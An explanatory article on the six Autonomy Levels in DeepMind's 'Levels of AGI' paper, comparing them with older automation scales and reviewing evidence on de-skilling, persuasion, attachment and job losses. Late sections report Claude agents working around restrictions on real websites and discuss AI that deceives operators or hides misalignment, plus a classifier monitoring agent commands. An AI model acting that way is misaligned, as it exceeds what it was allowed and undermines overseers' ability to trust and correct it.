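# The Levels of Autonomy in Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper

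## Why does the paper have a second scheme for autonomy?

The Levels of Autonomy are a six-step scale that describes how a person and an AI system share a task. At Autonomy Level 0 the person works without any AI, and at Autonomy Level 5 the AI works on its own. Eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the scale in 2023, in a paper whose main aim was to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper also grades what AI systems can do, but those grades leave out how much of the work people hand over, which the autonomy scale covers.

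### The paper and its versions

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out both schemes in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, works on how people interact with computers. Her co-authors include Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind who helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s.

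Morris and colleagues posted the first version on 4 November 2023, under a slightly different title. In July 2024 they published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view. It reports no experiments and proposes no benchmark, so the entries in its tables are estimates and predictions. A revision of 24 September 2025 renamed the fourth grade of capability from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", so older commentary uses the earlier word.

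### What the capability grades measure

The first scheme rates a system on generality and on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people. "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. These cut-offs are stricter than they look because the comparison leaves out adults who lack the skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

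Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance, and it is either Narrow or General. "Levels of AGI" rates AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence, as Superhuman Narrow AI because it does a single task better than the world's top scientists. The paper rates the ChatGPT of 2023, which could attempt a very wide range of tasks but fell short of the median skilled adult on most of them, as Emerging AGI. The grade is a minimum over most cognitive tasks, so a general system may do much better on some of them. For example, the paper rates the best language models of 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding.

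Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that two values, Narrow and General, are too few for something as varied as generality. They proposed five levels of generality for AI agents, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks. Their objection also affects the autonomy scheme, because Morris and colleagues use the same two grades to state what capability each Autonomy Level needs.

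### The gap that the grades leave

Neither rating describes how people use the system, and this omission is deliberate. "Levels of AGI" sets out six principles for a good definition of AGI, including "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this principle, a system counts as AGI if it can demonstrably perform the required tasks at the required level, even if nobody ever deploys it.

The principle is a response to definitions like the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that a system produces economic value only after it is deployed, and that a capable system may not be deployed for legal, ethical or social reasons. If the test were whether a machine replaced workers, a change in labour law could decide whether it was an AGI. OpenAI's wording also makes autonomy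 part of the definition. Morris and colleagues leave it out, so on their account a laboratory could build an AGI and decide never to let it act alone.

Grading models by capability alone makes AGI easier to test for, but the grade is the same whether a model drafts a letter when a lawyer asks for one or answers the lawyer's mail overnight. Most people would want to know which one they were dealing with. According to "Levels of AGI", the interface, the task, the setting and the user all substantially affect risk.

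"Levels of AGI" gives a milder example of the gap between what a model can do and what its users get from it. DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, rates as Expert Narrow AI because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may have been only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. People who could write them were selling prompts on an online marketplace. The same model performed differently depending on how people used it, so the paper needed a second scale to describe the arrangement between a model and its user.

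### The six Autonomy Levels

The scale runs as follows:

- Autonomy Level 0, No AI: the person does everything.
- Autonomy Level 1, AI as a Tool: the person fully controls the task and uses AI to automate mundane parts of it.
- Autonomy Level 2, AI as a Consultant: the AI takes on a substantive role, but only when a person calls on it.
- Autonomy Level 3, AI as a Collaborator: the person and the AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks as they go.
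- Autonomy Level 4, AI as an Expert: the AI drives the interaction, while the person gives guidance and feedback or does sub-tasks.
- Autonomy Level 5, AI as an Agent: the AI is fully autonomous.

The name "Expert" is confusing because the paper uses it for both Autonomy Level 4 and a level of capability. DALL-E 2 is an Expert Narrow AI, but it is far below Autonomy Level 4 when somebody uses it to illustrate a birthday card.

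The table of Autonomy Levels in "Levels of AGI" has three further columns. The first gives example systems and uses, such as revising a text with a grammar checker for Autonomy Level 1. The second lists the AGI Levels that "unlock" each Autonomy Level, meaning the capability at which people could possibly, or would likely, deploy and adopt it successfully. The third gives example risks, such as losing skills by relying too much on a tool. Unlocking an Autonomy Level does not oblige anyone to use it, and "Levels of AGI" predicts that lower levels will often remain the better choice.

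### Older scales of automation

Engineers had graded automation long before "Levels of AGI". The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), in which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank laid out ten steps from full human control to full computer control. They were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles and of their mechanical arms and sensors. An operator at the surface could move an arm directly, or could hand a routine job, such as unscrewing a nut, to the computer and watch.

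In the wording that became standard, the computer at step 5 carries out its own suggestion if the person approves. At step 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. At step 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. These steps make it fairly clear why Morris and colleagues call the older scales "computer-centric". Each step describes what the computer does, and the steps differ in how much control the designer has given it. The person's role is to approve or object, and the scale leaves out what they want from the activity.

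One example for Autonomy Level 3 is a chess player who trains by playing against a chess program and analysing its games. The older scale leads us to ask who chooses the moves, which misses the purpose of the exercise: the player wants to get better at chess. A scale built around styles of interaction can at least describe that purpose.

The new scale also loses the distinction between steps 5 and 6 of the old one, which is whether an AI must get approval before each action or may act unless somebody stops it. Anyone who sets up an AI agent today has to choose between these, but the six Autonomy Levels do not record the choice. Either kind of AI could be at Autonomy Level 4.

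In 2000, Sheridan helped revise the ten steps with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. They divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere between manual and automatic. A radar system might collect and sort its data without help but leave every decision to the air traffic controller. Morris and colleagues cite this work but don't divide automation this way, so an Autonomy Level is a single number for the whole arrangement.

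The more obvious model for the levels of autonomy is the self-driving car scale from SAE International, an engineering society. In the abstract of the paper's early version, Morris and colleagues hoped their framework would provide a common language, as the driving levels had. The SAE scale also runs from 0 to 5. At level 1, the car can handle one function, such as steering or accelerating, while the driver does most of the rest. At level 4, it performs all the safety-critical driving, but only in certain areas and in defined weather. At level 5, it matches a human driver in every situation.

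An SAE level therefore mixes how well the car can drive with how much of the driving it does. Morris and colleagues separate the two. They would rate a level 5 car as Exceptional or Superhuman Narrow AI, but point out that people may still want a car with no automation, for instance to teach someone to drive.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had a more basic objection to all such scales, which was that they put automation and human control on one line, so more of one has to mean less of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) gave each its own axis. An airbag is high on automation and low on human control, because a crash leaves no time to consult anyone. Playing the piano is low on automation and high on human control. A well-designed surgical robot can be high on both, because it lets surgeons make finer incisions than they could by hand while they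 remain in charge.

Morris and colleagues cite this argument and call it compatible with their own view. They and Shneiderman both want designers to think about the person, but the Autonomy Levels fit his argument less well, because they still run along a single line from a person who does everything to an AI that does everything. A person has full control of an AI only at Autonomy Level 1, where the AI does the mundane parts. The surgical robot has no obvious place on this scale, because its share of the work is far from mundane and the surgeon has given up no control. Shneiderman also warned designers against thinking of computers as teammates or collaborators, and Morris and colleagues chose "collaborator" for Autonomy Level 3.

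### The cognitive framework of 2026

The 2023 paper left open which tasks a test for AGI should contain and how many of them a system should have to pass. DeepMind returned to measurement in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) present as a continuation of the Levels of AGI. Morris, Dafoe and Legg are among its authors.

They break general intelligence down into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. Evaluators first give the AI system a broad set of tasks that it has not seen before. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an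 upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the share of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of strengths and weaknesses, whereas the 2023 scheme gave a single grade. The comparison group has also changed, from adults who have the particular skill to a cross-section of educated adults.

Burnell and colleagues do not mention the Autonomy Levels. The word "autonomous" appears in their text only in an older definition of AGI that they quote. The public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), does not mention autonomy either. The closest they come is a discussion of what cognitive tests cannot show, including a system's propensities and its performance in the specific job it is meant for. Propensities are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how willing it is to take risks. They write that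 both need separate evaluations.

Some of the new tests could still help with the autonomy scale. Morris and colleagues suggested that Autonomy Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the AI has certain metacognitive and social abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for help. Burnell and colleagues find that metacognition and social cognition are among the faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these two faculties and of learning, attention and executive functions.

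Another choice by Burnell and colleagues makes capability and autonomy harder to separate. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and the software around the model, because people no longer use the model alone. They concede that this has an awkward consequence, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. A model with a web browser and the ability to run code may well score higher than the same model without them. Whether to give a model these tools is partly a decision about how much to let it do, and under this method that decision affects its measured capability.

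## What do the person and the AI do at each level, and what makes a level possible?

The Autonomy Levels differ in who sets the goal, who starts each exchange, who carries out the steps and who checks the result. Morris and colleagues define each level in a short phrase that specifies only some of this, so it helps to follow one job through the levels. Suppose Ana owns a hardware shop, can write code, and wants a program that tracks her stock.

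The table lists the capability that Morris and colleagues think would make each level possible. They call a general system at the Superhuman grade "artificial superintelligence".

| Autonomy Level | Possible with | Likely with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, No AI | no AI needed | no AI needed |
| 1, Tool | Emerging Narrow AI | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2, Consultant | Competent Narrow AI | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
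| 3, Collaborator | Emerging AGI | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | Exceptional Narrow AI | Expert AGI |
| 5, Agent | no entry | Exceptional AGI or artificial superintelligence |

### One program at six levels

Autonomy Level 0, "No AI", still allows ordinary software, since its examples include typing in a text editor as well as sketching with a pencil. Morris and colleagues also class compilers as non-AI. A compiler turns program text into instructions for the computer. So Ana stays at this level if she types her program in a text editor and compiles it. She decides what the program should do, writes it and tests it.

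At Autonomy Level 1, AI does only the mundane parts of a task. A traveller might use an app to translate a sign, for example. Ana still designs and writes the stock program, but her editor completes routine lines and she uses a search engine to look up error messages. The editor may make suggestions without being asked, and she accepts or rejects each one.

The paper's examples for Autonomy Level 2, AI as a Consultant, include a programmer who works faster with a model that generates code. Ana's case is similar. She asks the model for a function that subtracts each sale from the stock count, and it writes the whole function. She sets the goal, starts each exchange and tests the code before she uses it. If she closes her laptop, the model does nothing more until she comes back.

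At Autonomy Level 3, the person and the AI work as equals. The paper's examples are a chess player training with a chess-playing AI and entertainment through conversation with AI-generated personalities. If Ana and an AI were writing a stock-tracking program at this level, either could start an exchange, and each would write part of the program and check the other's part. Ana might ask for a warning when an item runs low. The AI might suggest that the warning depend on how long each supplier takes to deliver, and ask whether to begin with paint, which sells fastest.

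At Autonomy Level 4, the AI drives the interaction. "Levels of AGI" gives one example, the use of AI to advance scientific discovery, as in protein folding. At this level, Ana asks only for fewer empty shelves. The AI makes a plan, writes and tests the program, and asks her for anything it needs, such as a list of suppliers or a hand count of the nails. She tries the result and tells the AI what to change.

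At Autonomy Level 5 the AI is fully autonomous, and the paper's example is a personal assistant. An assistant that looks after Ana's affairs might notice the empty shelves, decide that a stock program would help, then write, test and start using it. Ana might hear about it afterwards. But "fully autonomous" could also describe an AI that she asked for a stock program and then left alone. The definition leaves open who sets the goal, which affects how real systems are classified.

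Some software already works much like this. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes having 16 AI agents write a compiler for the programming language C. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code "without active human intervention" over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three families of processor. Carlini chose the goal, so the project reaches Autonomy Level 5 only if full autonomy doesn't require the AI to choose its own goal.

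Other software starts the exchange itself. According to Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, can watch a team's chat channel and take up a problem before anyone tags it, which rules out Autonomy Level 2. Silas Alberti of Cognition expects that in a year or two, 90% of sessions will begin with the agent finding a problem and end with it messaging someone a fix. He is describing his own product, and a person who reads each fix before using it still decides whether to accept it.

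### Why does a Narrow system have to perform better?

Morris and colleagues generally require higher performance from Narrow systems than from general ones. For example, a Narrow system has to be Expert before Autonomy Level 2 becomes likely, while a general system only has to be Emerging, two grades lower.

The reason is that the two grades measure different things. A Narrow system's grade describes its performance on the one task, or small set of tasks, it does. A general system's grade is a minimum, so an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks. People can consult it on those and do the rest themselves. Ana could have used a 2023 language model as a Consultant for the simpler parts of her program.

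This works only if people know where a model is strong. The paper's examples of Autonomy Level 2 also include relying on a language model to summarise a set of documents. Yet Morris and colleagues rate the models of 2023 as only Emerging on tasks that involve factuality, which a useful summary needs. People adopted models for summaries, but they may have trusted them too much.

The explanation also makes the overall grade less informative. If Ana can hand over the coding because the model codes well, she needs to know its grade at coding, and its performance at most other tasks hardly matters. Morris and colleagues accept part of this, writing that uneven abilities may unlock higher Autonomy Levels for particular tasks.

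Better performance does not by itself raise a system's level of autonomy, though. The paper rates grammar checkers as Expert Narrow AI, one grade above the performance that makes Autonomy Level 1 likely, yet people still use them as tools. It rates the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman Narrow AI, but a player who trains with such a program is using it at Autonomy Level 3.

### Do the paper's examples fit their levels?

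Recommender systems are hard to assign to one level. Morris and colleagues place "consuming most entertainment via a sophisticated recommender system" at Autonomy Level 2 ("Consultant"), where the AI acts only when a person invokes it. That label fits a list of suggestions better than an endless feed. A viewer opens the app and can close it, but in between, the system may choose each video and start the next one without a request, while the viewer watches or skips. This looks more like Autonomy Level 4, where the AI drives and the person gives feedback.

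A biologist studying protein folding chooses a protein, enters its amino-acid sequence into a program such as AlphaFold and gets back a predicted shape. The program does not propose the next protein or request anything from the biologist. It has a substantive role but works only when someone invokes it, which is the definition of Autonomy Level 2.

A research system that chose its own experiments and asked people to run them would be a better example of Autonomy Level 4 than the biologist's program. The strongest argument for putting the program at that level is that the biologist defers to it on a question no person could answer as well, but that is a fact about its capability. If capability decides the Autonomy Level, the autonomy scheme partly repeats the capability scheme, though the two were meant to be separate.

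The level also depends on what counts as the task. AlphaFold does nearly all the work of predicting a protein's shape, but that prediction is only one step in developing a drug, a project that people run. The sign-reading app at Autonomy Level 1 is similarly ambiguous. Translation is a mundane part of finding one's way around a foreign city, but it is the whole task when the goal is to read a sign, and a traveller who doesn't know the language can't check it. Morris and colleagues give no rule for where a task begins and ends, so two people could assign different levels to the same use of the same program.

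The name of Autonomy Level 5 also causes practical confusion, because companies now sell many products as "agents". In *Defining AI Agents*, Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent reprint Autonomy Levels 1 to 5 and warn at Level 5 that this use of "agent" differs from the historical one and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. They quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A coding agent that runs only when Ana gives it a job could meet this definition and still be at Autonomy Level 2. Citing work from 2025, Lassiter and Bent also write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

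### Driverless taxis and the missing Narrow route

The table lists no Narrow level of AI that makes Autonomy Level 5 possible. Driverless taxis challenge this, because they do a single task with nobody at the wheel. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Over more than 270 million driverless miles, the company counts 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

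These figures compare Waymo with human drivers as a group, so they don't establish the cars' grade in the first scheme. A car that beats the average driver by a wide margin may not beat 99% of drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software also changes constantly, so data from older miles may not describe today's cars.

Reimer also denies that the cars are autonomous. "It is highly automated," he said, "but there is a lot of human components behind the scenes." Remote staff can step in when a car has trouble. If their help counts as doing sub-tasks, a ride is at Autonomy Level 4. That fits the table, which lists this level as possible with an Exceptional Narrow AI.

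I don't think that reading works well, though it keeps the table consistent. Morris and colleagues expect an AI at Autonomy Level 5 to know when to consult people, so occasional calls for help don't rule out that level for a taxi. A stronger reason not to place Waymo's cars at Level 5 is that they sometimes fail to recognise trouble. In November 2026, three of them entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and in a separate incident one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The state barred the driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in every market.

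The taxis kept running on city streets while Waymo continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This fits level 4 of Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's autonomy scale, which *Defining AI Agents* reproduces. At that level, the system does every task in certain circumstances, and people oversee it in the rest. Morris and colleagues can describe Waymo's arrangement by assigning one Autonomy Level to city streets and a lower one to freeways. But if city streets get Autonomy Level 5, their table needs a Narrow entry at that level.

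How capable an AI must be to work fully autonomously depends heavily on how much harm its mistakes can do, which the paper's unlocking column leaves out. "Levels of AGI" rates toxicity detectors, which flag abusive comments, as Competent Narrow AI. A website could let one delete comments unsupervised, and its owners might be content with the result, because a wrongly deleted comment usually does little harm. A driverless taxi has to perform far better because its mistakes can kill people.

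### Have general systems reached Autonomy Level 5?

For general systems, the table links Autonomy Level 5 to Exceptional AGI or superintelligence and lists no lower grade at which it is possible. The September 2025 revision still marks autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". It also still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", although the paper's ratings of particular models date from 2023.

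According to the table, if the best general models were still only Emerging AGI, Consultant would be likely and Collaborator possible. Devin and the agents that wrote the C compiler have more autonomy than either level describes. Models may have climbed the AGI Levels since 2023, or high autonomy may take less capability than Morris and colleagues predicted. It is hard to tell which, because their paper contains no test for assigning a model its AGI Level. They could also reply that these models are Expert at coding and weaker elsewhere, so their prediction is difficult to refute.

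Even the Autonomy Level can be hard to assign, as a mathematical project from August 2026 shows. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to rewrite a simplified version of it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic described the agents' work as "largely autonomous", with human mathematical input limited to occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as that a certain theorem should "be done soon".

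The case for Autonomy Level 4 is that the agents drove the work and a person gave guidance. People also chose the theorem and rescued the project when it was failing. In early attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had helped design. It kept a shared map of the statements still to prove.

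The case for Autonomy Level 5 is that the people did little once the run began. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, usually checked that each was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones this way. They also kept and revised their own plan. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated that the rest of a major step would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. Lean then checked the proof, so no mathematician had to read its 13 million lines to know that it was valid.

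Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that in a later run, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher or anyone else steering them. The agents also had more help at the start. People gave them 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the August proof. People also made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. During the run, the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

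The August team began with a single line and got occasional advice, while the later team was given a route to follow at the start but got no advice on the mathematics. A single Autonomy Level can't show both how much help a team got beforehand and how much it got along the way. The later team was also under close automatic supervision. Its agents had no internet access, and a classifier checked whether each command and file edit was allowed before it took effect.

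The August run seems to fit Autonomy Level 4, because Peng's instructions are the kind of guidance that the level's definition describes. The later run comes closer to Autonomy Level 5, if an AI can be fully autonomous while following a goal and a route that people chose. Neither run is much like the personal assistant in the table, which would have to handle many tasks and vague wishes. Lean would reject a faulty proof, so it was unusually safe to leave the mathematics to the agents. Ana has no program that can check whether a stock system suits her shop, so she would have to keep checking the work of an equally capable model herself.

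## What risks do the authors attach to each level, and have they appeared?

Morris and colleagues list example risks for each of the five Autonomy Levels that involve AI:

| Autonomy Level | Example risks |
| --- | --- |
| 0, No AI | only those that exist already |
| 1, Tool | de-skilling; disruption of established industries |
| 2, Consultant | over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
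| 3, Collaborator | anthropomorphisation; rapid societal change |
| 4, Expert | societal-scale ennui; mass labour displacement; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5, Agent | misalignment; concentration of power |

"Levels of AGI" reports no data on these risks and mostly doesn't explain how a level would lead to them. The risk column lists what each level introduces, so a risk from a low level presumably remains at the higher ones. For example, someone who forgets how to spell because of a grammar checker could forget just as easily with an AI that writes whole letters.

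### Risks that come with capability

Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues tie risks to the AGI Levels rather than the Levels of Autonomy. Below Expert AGI, they expect most risk to come from what people do with AI, by accident or out of malice. At Expert AGI, they expect fewer mistakes in tasks but more job losses, as AI becomes able to replace workers in one industry after another.

"Levels of AGI" says extreme risks are most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and above. For example, an AI that outperforms its operators might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal. The paper also warns that a model may be dangerous if it becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning.

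The risks the paper assigns to capability levels largely match those it assigns to autonomy levels. It lists job losses as a risk of both Expert AGI and Autonomy Level 4, which Expert AGI makes likely. It lists misalignment as a risk of both Exceptional AGI and Autonomy Level 5. But if capability and autonomy rise together, it is hard to tell which caused a particular harm. To find out, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

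### Do people lose skills to a tool?

De-skilling means losing a skill through lack of practice, and the best evidence for it comes from colonoscopy. The doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, while software draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still moves the camera and decides what to remove. This use of software fits Autonomy Level 1 fairly well, although spotting polyps is hardly a mundane part of the job.

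In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations in which the doctors worked without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of de-skilling and cautions that the study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain the fall.

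A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI software. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after they stopped using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after they stopped was no different from the rate before they started. The experienced doctors' rates barely changed across the three phases.

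The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that de-skilling may fade once people stop using the tool. That is only mildly reassuring, because people usually keep using a useful tool, and they need the old skill when it fails. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest effect, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

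### Can a chatbot manipulate the people who consult it?

Over-trust means relying on an AI more than its accuracy justifies. A Consultant carries this risk because people often consult it about things they can't check themselves. A recommender system could radicalise viewers by repeatedly showing them extreme videos because those videos hold their attention. In targeted manipulation, an AI uses information about a person to choose the message most likely to sway them.

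Targeting has turned out to add little to a model's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with a language model that tried to change their mind on a political issue. Giving the models information about the person, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction, compared with 78% under others.

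In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, whom they paid to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

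The same experiments give some evidence of over-trust. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner was making things up. But five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. It is unclear how many people would argue about policy with a chatbot for that long in their own time. Neither set of experiments tested radicalisation.

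These experiments don't fit Autonomy Level 2 neatly either, because the researchers, not the participants, gave the AI its goal. The scale doesn't account for a third party with its own purpose for the conversation, such as a political campaign or a company, though manipulation usually involves one.

### Do people become attached to AI companions?

Anthropomorphisation means treating something that isn't human as if it were. Morris and colleagues give the example of parasocial relationships, which are one-sided bonds like those viewers form with television presenters. An AI that chats as an equal could easily encourage them.

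Researchers at MIT and OpenAI looked for such effects in a four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

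A British trial avoided the first problem by assigning the AI's manner at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of one language model to produce five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences. Each of 2,028 adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

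People who had the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. They also rated the AI 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though most participants still saw it as more of a tool. Their emotional and social health was no better. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off.

This trial comes close to a test that would separate the effects of capability and autonomy, but neither scheme explains its result well. All five versions came from one model, people used them on the same schedule, and they found the warm and cold ones about equally helpful. The AGI Level and Autonomy Level stayed the same, but people's attachment differed between versions. In the persuasion experiments, slower and shorter replies were also enough to remove the AI's advantage. Morris and colleagues write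 that interfaces affect risk, but an Autonomy Level doesn't cover an AI's warmth or writing speed.

Attachment also appears outside Autonomy Level 3. A third of the people in the British trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Most of them had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which the same person might also use as a Consultant.

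### Has AI displaced workers?

Two of the risks at Autonomy Level 4, societal-scale ennui and the decline of human exceptionalism, are hard to measure. Societal-scale ennui would be widespread listlessness, perhaps because AI did most of the work that once made people feel useful. Human exceptionalism, the belief that people are special, might weaken if AI led in science and other fields where people had excelled. Mass labour displacement, another risk at this level, should be visible in employment records.

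*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Its researchers name AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

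Studies that compare occupations provide stronger evidence that AI reduces employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25. These workers' employment fell by 16% relative to others in the occupations most exposed to AI, even after the researchers allowed for shocks to particular firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady.

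New graduates show a similar pattern. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rated each college major by how exposed its graduates' usual jobs were to AI. According to the Census Bureau's summary, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates of the most exposed majors, and earnings fell by 13%.

None of these studies recorded an Autonomy Level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest. They found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, which suggests that how much people hand over matters. But an employer can hire fewer people without an AI at Autonomy Level 4. If Consultants let four programmers do the work of five, the firm may not replace the fifth when she leaves.

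Slower hiring could also lead to de-skilling. Irwin and Brown report a warning that young workers will miss out on the routine tasks that would have given them experience. These workers might never acquire a skill, unlike the doctors in the colonoscopy studies, who already had one. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026.

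### The alignment condition at Autonomy Level 5

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that the people responsible for it did not intend. The other risk at this level is that power could become concentrated. Governments and companies now need many people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse, but anyone with enough autonomous agents would need fewer people.

Power could also concentrate at much lower levels of autonomy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive models could decide which positions those models argue for.

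Small cases of misaligned behaviour have already occurred. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. This is one company's account of its own models, and a list of incidents does not show how often they happen. The agents also may not have been at Autonomy Level 5, since people had set their tasks.

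These incidents expose a tension in the definition of Autonomy Level 5. Morris and colleagues write that the level implicitly assumes an AI that can act "in an aligned fashion" without continuous oversight, yet misalignment is the first risk they list for it. Taken literally, this assumption rules out the risk, because a misaligned AI would not qualify as Autonomy Level 5.

On a charitable reading, alignment is a condition for using the level successfully, and the risk column describes what can happen when people give an AI full autonomy because they wrongly believe it is aligned. Similarly, licensed drivers are presumed competent, but crashes are still the main risk of driving.

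Even on this reading, people need a way to tell whether the condition holds. An Exceptional AGI could do very well on performance tests while pursuing the wrong goals. Morris and colleagues also think an AI might begin to deceive its operators at the Exceptional AGI level, and a deceptive AI would try to look aligned. The capability that makes Autonomy Level 5 likely may therefore make it harder to check whether that level is safe to use.

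The metacognition tests the authors propose would help only partly, because an AI may know when it should ask for help and still not ask.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argue that the more control people cede to an AI agent, the greater the risks to people. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported incoming Soviet missiles. People checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was wrong, but an autonomous system with the power to respond might not have made that check.

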